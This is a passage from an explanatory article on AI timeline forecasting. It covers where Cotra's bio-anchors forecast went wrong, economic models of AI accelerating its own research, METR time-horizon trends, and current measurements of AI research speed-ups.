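Christiano fairly argued, about the track record, that anyone who claims a method never works has to say what works better. He thought Moravec's forecast looked more reasonable in hindsight than the views Yudkowsky himself held ten years after it. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control, a forecast he now readily calls a mistake.

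### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

Several of Cotra's assumptions can already be compared with what happened, although nobody can yet say for certain that her median of 2052 is wrong, because AGI has not arrived. John Crox made this comparison in 2025 for Davidson's later version of the model, using data from Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten applies most of his criticisms to Cotra.

| Yearly growth | Cotra | Measured |
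|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of Cotra's error on a logarithmic scale. She was close on chip prices and spending. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest of the error to longer training runs, which she had not modelled separately. But longer runs also cost more, so if "spending" means the cost of a whole run, the rest of the error is a modest underestimate of spending.

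Cotra warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which implies that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure their progress on a system nobody has trained.

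In the simplified model, using 1.7 instead of 1.3 would have brought the date forward from 2041 to 2037. Her adjustment therefore delayed the forecast date by about three and a half years. The low starting figure, which came from a target that was easy to meet by 2020, added nearly five more.

The measured rate is also uncertain. At 1.8 times a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' estimated range for language models, the simplified model gives 2037 instead of 2033. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many methods save more compute in larger runs, some of the "algorithmic" error came from failing to foresee how hardware growth would make existing methods more valuable.

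Crox reran Davidson's model with the newer figures and got AGI in 2030. Davidson's model also allows AI to speed up its own development, so this result is not quite a corrected version of Cotra's forecast. The simplified model gives 2031 without that effect, but only by assuming that growth of more than tenfold a year continues until then.

#### The untested requirement

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that estimating the requirement was always the hard part and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong. In his version of the model, Kokotajlo replaced her anchors with his own estimate of the requirement. After adjusting each of her parameters to a value he thought more accurate, he got a median of about 2030.

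So far, the evidence counts only against the lowest requirements. The largest known training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that was worth

5 × 10^26 × 3^5 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

with 2020 methods. This is 12 times the median for the lifetime anchor, and it did not produce transformative AI. But at Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, the same run was worth only 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still below that median. Even the case against her lowest anchor therefore depends on how fast algorithms have improved.

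Astral Codex Ten also rules out the short horizon because AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are not yet AGI. That evidence comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. Cotra's horizon is how long trainers must wait for feedback, so the two may differ. By compute alone, the 2025 training run was still about 80 times too small for the short-horizon median. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers will reach that median in 2027 and the medium-horizon one in about 2030. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by then, that would be much stronger evidence that her requirement was too low.

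The requirement could also be too high. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* highlights a comment by David Schneider-Joseph about Cotra's assumption that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than its biological counterpart. Removing a penalty of that size would bring the date forward by four and a half years in the simplified model at her growth rate.

#### Whether the median came first

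Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's parameters could be adjusted too freely. He cited Platt's law, a half-joking observation that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Her 2020 report fit the pattern, with a median close to 2050. An Astral Codex Ten reader commenting on the retrospective similarly suggested that social pressure had led to a respectable date. The reader thought that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, some other parameter might have changed to compensate.

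Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little choice of figure, and that even rounding its result up instead of down would have given too late a date. The reader answered that her 2022 revision listed about five reasons for an earlier date, and none of them was simply a faster rate for algorithms. She could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 by making other reasonable choices. This shows that the model was flexible, but it is weak evidence about why she chose as she did. A critic similarly asked Kokotajlo whether he had picked parameters to suit an early date he already believed in. He said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already think.

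Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified a more definite fault in Cotra's model, which gave the requirement a wide distribution but used single values for important rates such as algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. She therefore treated her least-researched number as known, and her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast that Astral Codex Ten considers current in 2026.

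Some newer forecasting models base the requirement on the measured performance of real AI systems rather than on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. The forecasters still have to decide how long a coding task an AI must be able to complete to reach that level.

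## Models in which AI speeds up its own development

An AI that could replace a company's programmers could also help build the next AI, so the skill behind AI development would no longer be only human. The number of AIs doing research would depend on how many copies the available chips could run, and their ability would depend on their algorithms. Better algorithms would increase research effort, which would in turn improve the algorithms further.

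As ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires ever more research effort, which AI could also supply. If the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough, progress would speed up even without new chips.

### The condition for acceleration

In the equation for new ideas, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is

c × R^λ ÷ A^β,

where R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays constant. If better methods make an AI researcher ten times cheaper to run, the same chips can run ten times as many. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so R = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

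c × (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the exponent of A is positive and each improvement speeds up the next. If the two are equal, growth is constant. If λ is smaller, growth slows, even though AI does all the research and the AI workforce keeps growing.

The table shows how long later doublings of efficiency take if the first takes six months.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
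|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| −0.5 | 8.5 months | 2 years | 11 years |

In the top row, the doublings take less than 21 months in total, however many there are, so the formula implies infinite efficiency by then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This acceleration can be temporary, because the returns to research may fall as it continues.

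The time needed to train each new model also limits the process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth cannot head towards infinity unless the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential. A better method does not improve the AI researchers until somebody trains a model with it, and the tenth doubling in the top row leaves only eight days for training. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in 2026 and found that very fast transitions to superhuman AI became less likely.

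The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency is generous, because experiments need chips too. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute is 1, and that researchers contribute a share α of research effort. If experimental compute stays constant, effort rises only as A^α, and growth accelerates only if

α × λ > β, which is the same as λ ÷ β > 1 ÷ α.

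*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* cites estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, the returns to research. With that α, returns would have to exceed 1.5 for progress to speed up without more chips, so OpenAI could automate all its researchers and still see progress slow down if its chip supply stopped growing. If α is only a third, roughly researchers' share of the cost of developing a model, returns would have to exceed 3. Of the kinds of software Erdil and colleagues studied, only satisfiability solvers had an estimate that high.

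The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion, but based on these figures, such a machine might not lead to one.

### Automation that starts before AGI

AI can bring AGI forward long before it does all the research. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses Cotra's method of estimating from the brain how much compute AGI needs, but it lets AI take over software and hardware research one task at a time. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson estimated the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks and one that can do all of them. As AI crosses this gap, it automates more tasks. This increases research effort, which improves the algorithms and lets AI do still more tasks.

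For a given requirement, a wider gap brings AGI forward because AI starts to help sooner. In the illustrative timetable, AGI was six orders of magnitude away and developers covered 1.18 of them a year, so the wait was 5.1 years. If AI doubled that pace over the last two orders of magnitude, the wait would be 4.2 years. If it doubled the pace over the last four, the wait would be 3.4 years.

With its original settings, Davidson's model put AGI in 2040. Crox updated the figures for compute and algorithms, which moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The earlier date reflects those updates rather than new evidence about how much AI speeds up research.

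*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, also includes the rest of the economy. AI automates some of people's work, output grows, and society invests part of the extra output in chips and research, which lets AI automate more. The result depends mainly on investment, because it pays for both better hardware and better algorithms. The model includes limits on how fast society can build chip factories and data centres but leaves out shortages of data.

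GATE finds the investment path an ideal planner would choose to give people the most valuable consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much work a larger model will automate. Real investors don't know this and would probably invest less, so Epoch AI also offers a version with uncertainty. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

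### Forecasting from the calendar

Both of these models need an estimate of how much effective compute AGI takes. A simpler method is to plot what AI can do against the date and extend the line. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizon the best measure for this. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its estimated success rate is one half.

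METR measured a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but it has grown faster recently. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. A correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months and his colleague Eli Lifland at 4.5.

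METR's tasks are now too short to follow the trend much further. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to find skilled people to do them. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027.

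If the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, it would have to double about 3.4 more times to reach a month of full-time work, which is about 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months | Early 2028 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 |
| 89 days | January 2027 |

These forecasts use time as their only input, but over the same years chips and algorithms improved, the number of researchers grew, and researchers got more help from AI. The trend line fits equally well whichever of these changes caused the trend.

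Two forecasters could agree that the horizon doubles every four months but disagree about the cause. One thinks growth in compute explains the whole trend, because it also allowed the extra experiments that produced better algorithms. The other thinks ideas from people and AI explain it. If the growth rate of compute halves in 2028, the first would expect the doubling time to lengthen to eight months, and the second would expect no change. By 2032 their forecasts would differ by a factor of 64, although they agreed about every measurement up to 2028.

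The faster growth since 2024 is just as hard to interpret. AI may already be speeding up its own development, or each doubling of the horizon may be getting easier. Kokotajlo leaned towards a less dramatic explanation, that companies had begun using much more compute for reinforcement learning. He pointed out that progress on other benchmarks had sped up too. If he is right, growth should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute and can't keep expanding so quickly.

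### If compute drives the trend

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes the first forecaster's position. In the main version of its model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Neither human nor AI researchers can make up for a shortage of it, so the model rules out acceleration on fixed hardware by assumption. Algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ ÷ β times as fast as experimental compute. If training compute grows at the same rate as experimental compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate doubles the horizon's doubling time.

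This result holds only if a given percentage increase in compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, whatever the scale. In a rough test using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, ten times as much training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

OpenAI projects that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. In that case, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the earlier trend continued. At 80 per cent success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If larger models also gain less from each increase in compute, even a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success would arrive seven years late instead of two.

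The dates are probably outdated because they are based on the slower trend from 2019 to 2025. The delays are still a useful warning to anyone who extends the trend past 2028.

With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth rate of compute lowers the horizon's growth rate by about 45 per cent instead of 50. One reason the difference is so small is that OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year in the calculation, much more slowly than its compute. The model leaves out AI researchers, whose numbers could grow far faster.

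### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model includes both AI researchers and a limited supply of compute for experiments. It has three stages. In the first, AI becomes what the project calls an Automated Coder and takes over all the coding. In the second, AI improves its research taste until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research itself.

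Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of compute to run them. The pace of progress then depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, because better-chosen experiments produce more progress from the same chips. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes less time than the last. With Lifland's median settings and no other improvements, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, but in 38 per cent of the simulations the doublings get faster.

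The project's earlier model, built for a scenario called *AI 2027*, shows how much the treatment of this feedback matters. With median settings, it gave January 2027 for a milestone slightly harder than an Automated Coder, while the new model gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from giving partial automation a smaller effect. The earlier model left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research effort permanently doubled the growth rate of efficiency. Another year came from treating experimental compute as an input.

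#### The forecasts of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts again in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because new models had continued the faster growth in time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability, from three years of work to one.

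Such judgements strongly affect the predicted dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model for depending too much on one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

One reason the AI Futures Project expects the doublings to get easier is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Doubling at a constant rate would never reach that. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. But it is hard to tell a 10 per cent reduction per doubling from a 5 per cent one with several years of data, especially when METR can't measure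 the longest horizons.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. One extends the relation between AI capabilities and the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which its forecasters prefer, uses the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so the wait is

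5 × log₂ 19 = 21 months.

This also depends on the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 times roughly the lowest plausible value. If that were the true figure and the doubling time were still five months, the wait would be almost four years.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, which also share the rest of the model. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers, but admit they may have favoured their existing views. Their dates also now assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible and that governments do not intervene to slow it down.

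The four models use different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Model | What AI can speed up | What mainly decides the date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Software and hardware research | Requirement based on the brain | AGI in 2040, or around 2030 with updated figures |
| GATE | The whole economy | Investment | AGI in 2034 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Nothing | Experimental and training compute | One-month horizon in 2033 |
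| AI Futures Project | Coding, then choice of experiments | Growth in coding ability | Automated Coder in 2028 or 2030 (medians of early 2026) |

### How much AI speeds up research now

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls AI's effect on the speed of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It notes that AI companies are best placed to measure this effect. Most available figures do come from these companies, which have commercial reasons to present their products as useful.

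Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each part of it. In the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic found no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress.

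The two findings are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast.

That is well below double. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

Other measures of the speed-up vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and the AI Futures Project cite these figures:

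| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | About 4x | Their own estimates |
| Speed-up of technical workers in a METR survey | 1.4x to 2x | Their own estimates |
| Speed-up in a METR study | 1.04x to 1.2x | METR's measurements |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8x | Anthropic's records |
| Research decisions on which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers | 64% | Anthropic's comparison |

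METR thinks its measurements are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. The eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the effect on progress, since an AI can write a lot of code that a person would consider unnecessary. The result on research decisions is more interesting because it concerns taste. Claude models from 2025 had beaten human researchers only half the time.

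An independent test of AI agents as researchers had less encouraging results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two questions are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the result fits the AI Futures Project's view that coding and research taste are separate abilities and that AI develops coding ability first.

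### Whether the feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines such figures into a rough test. It measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Raising the index by one point takes about 15 per cent more effective compute. If the returns to research are 1, a 15 per cent rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient. In that case, the feedback sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

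Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. If AI now makes them four times as fast, the average gain per point is

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent.

That is below the threshold. Reaching 15 per cent would have taken an elevenfold speed-up. The paper concludes that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but the feedback is probably getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

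The conclusion is sensitive to the figures. The table repeats the calculation with other values that the research supports.

| Assumption | Gain in effort per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's figures | 9% | 15% |
| AI makes engineers only twice as fast | 4% | 15% |
| Engineers contribute a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

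With the fastest recent estimate of algorithmic progress, the feedback would already be self-sustaining. That result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding in the Opus 5.5 system card, and it relies on the fourfold speed-up, which, according to the paper, is very likely too high. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the paper assumes, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

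Forecasters disagree about the next few years too. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, since an AI could build its successor without tripling that growth rate.

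Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still make AGI arrive sooner. In the illustrative timetable, if AI assistance raised the growth of algorithmic efficiency from threefold to fivefold a year and kept it there, the wait for AGI would fall from 5.1 years to 4.3.

AI could also speed up its own development without leading directly to AGI. Agents may become very good at making training more efficient, a task whose results a computer can check quickly, but remain poor at work that is hard to check. Even within training, one part may limit the gains from improving another. Suppose that two necessary processes each use half the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls only by about half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", a burst of progress that ends when the neglected part limits further gains.

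### Does compute limit the feedback?

The effect of unlimited AI researchers depends on whether they can replace experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle with their data. In one hypothetical case, researchers and experimental compute are equally important today, and AI then multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000 while experimental compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
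|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 1 | 32x |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would only double research effort, because nearly all of them would be waiting for chips. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need chips to run, so running more of them can leave less compute for experiments.

There is evidence that many methods help only in large training runs. This makes it more likely that compute would limit how much AI can speed up its own development, because AI could invent excellent methods that nobody had enough chips to use.

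METR has also found that agents run out of useful ideas quickly. It had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and counted the cost of running both the agents and their experiments. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. METR estimated from interviews that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, with returns that diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve of progress against spending comes from a single run. It suggests that spending more on today's agents would not help much, but a model with better research taste might keep finding improvements for longer.

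However, progress may need less compute than past research suggests. Companies had more chips every year, so they mostly had reason to look for methods that work well in large runs. If compute stopped growing, they could direct AI researchers towards methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Lifland expects companies with a huge supply of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments, so he forecasts somewhat faster progress after coding is fully automated than he otherwise would.

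Better taste also reduces the compute a discovery takes, and there are early signs that AI's taste is improving. Besides Anthropic's 64 per cent, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. But taste can't remove the limit entirely, because even a perfect researcher has to run the experiments that succeed.

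In practice, more capable AI also increases the supply of chips, because it earns more money and companies spend much of it on computing. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a data centre takes about two years to build, so this feedback is much slower than the feedback through software. It can help a company that expects to reach AGI in 2032 much more than one that expects to reach it in 2028.

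A compute limit therefore seems most likely to hold for new designs that researchers can test only at full size. It is least convincing for coding, data preparation and small improvements to existing methods, where AI already saves people time and experiments need little compute. How much sooner the feedback can bring AGI depends on which kind of progress is still missing. If AGI needs a new design as different from the transformer as the transformer was from the LSTM, a million AI researchers might still have to wait for a cluster large enough to test their ideas.
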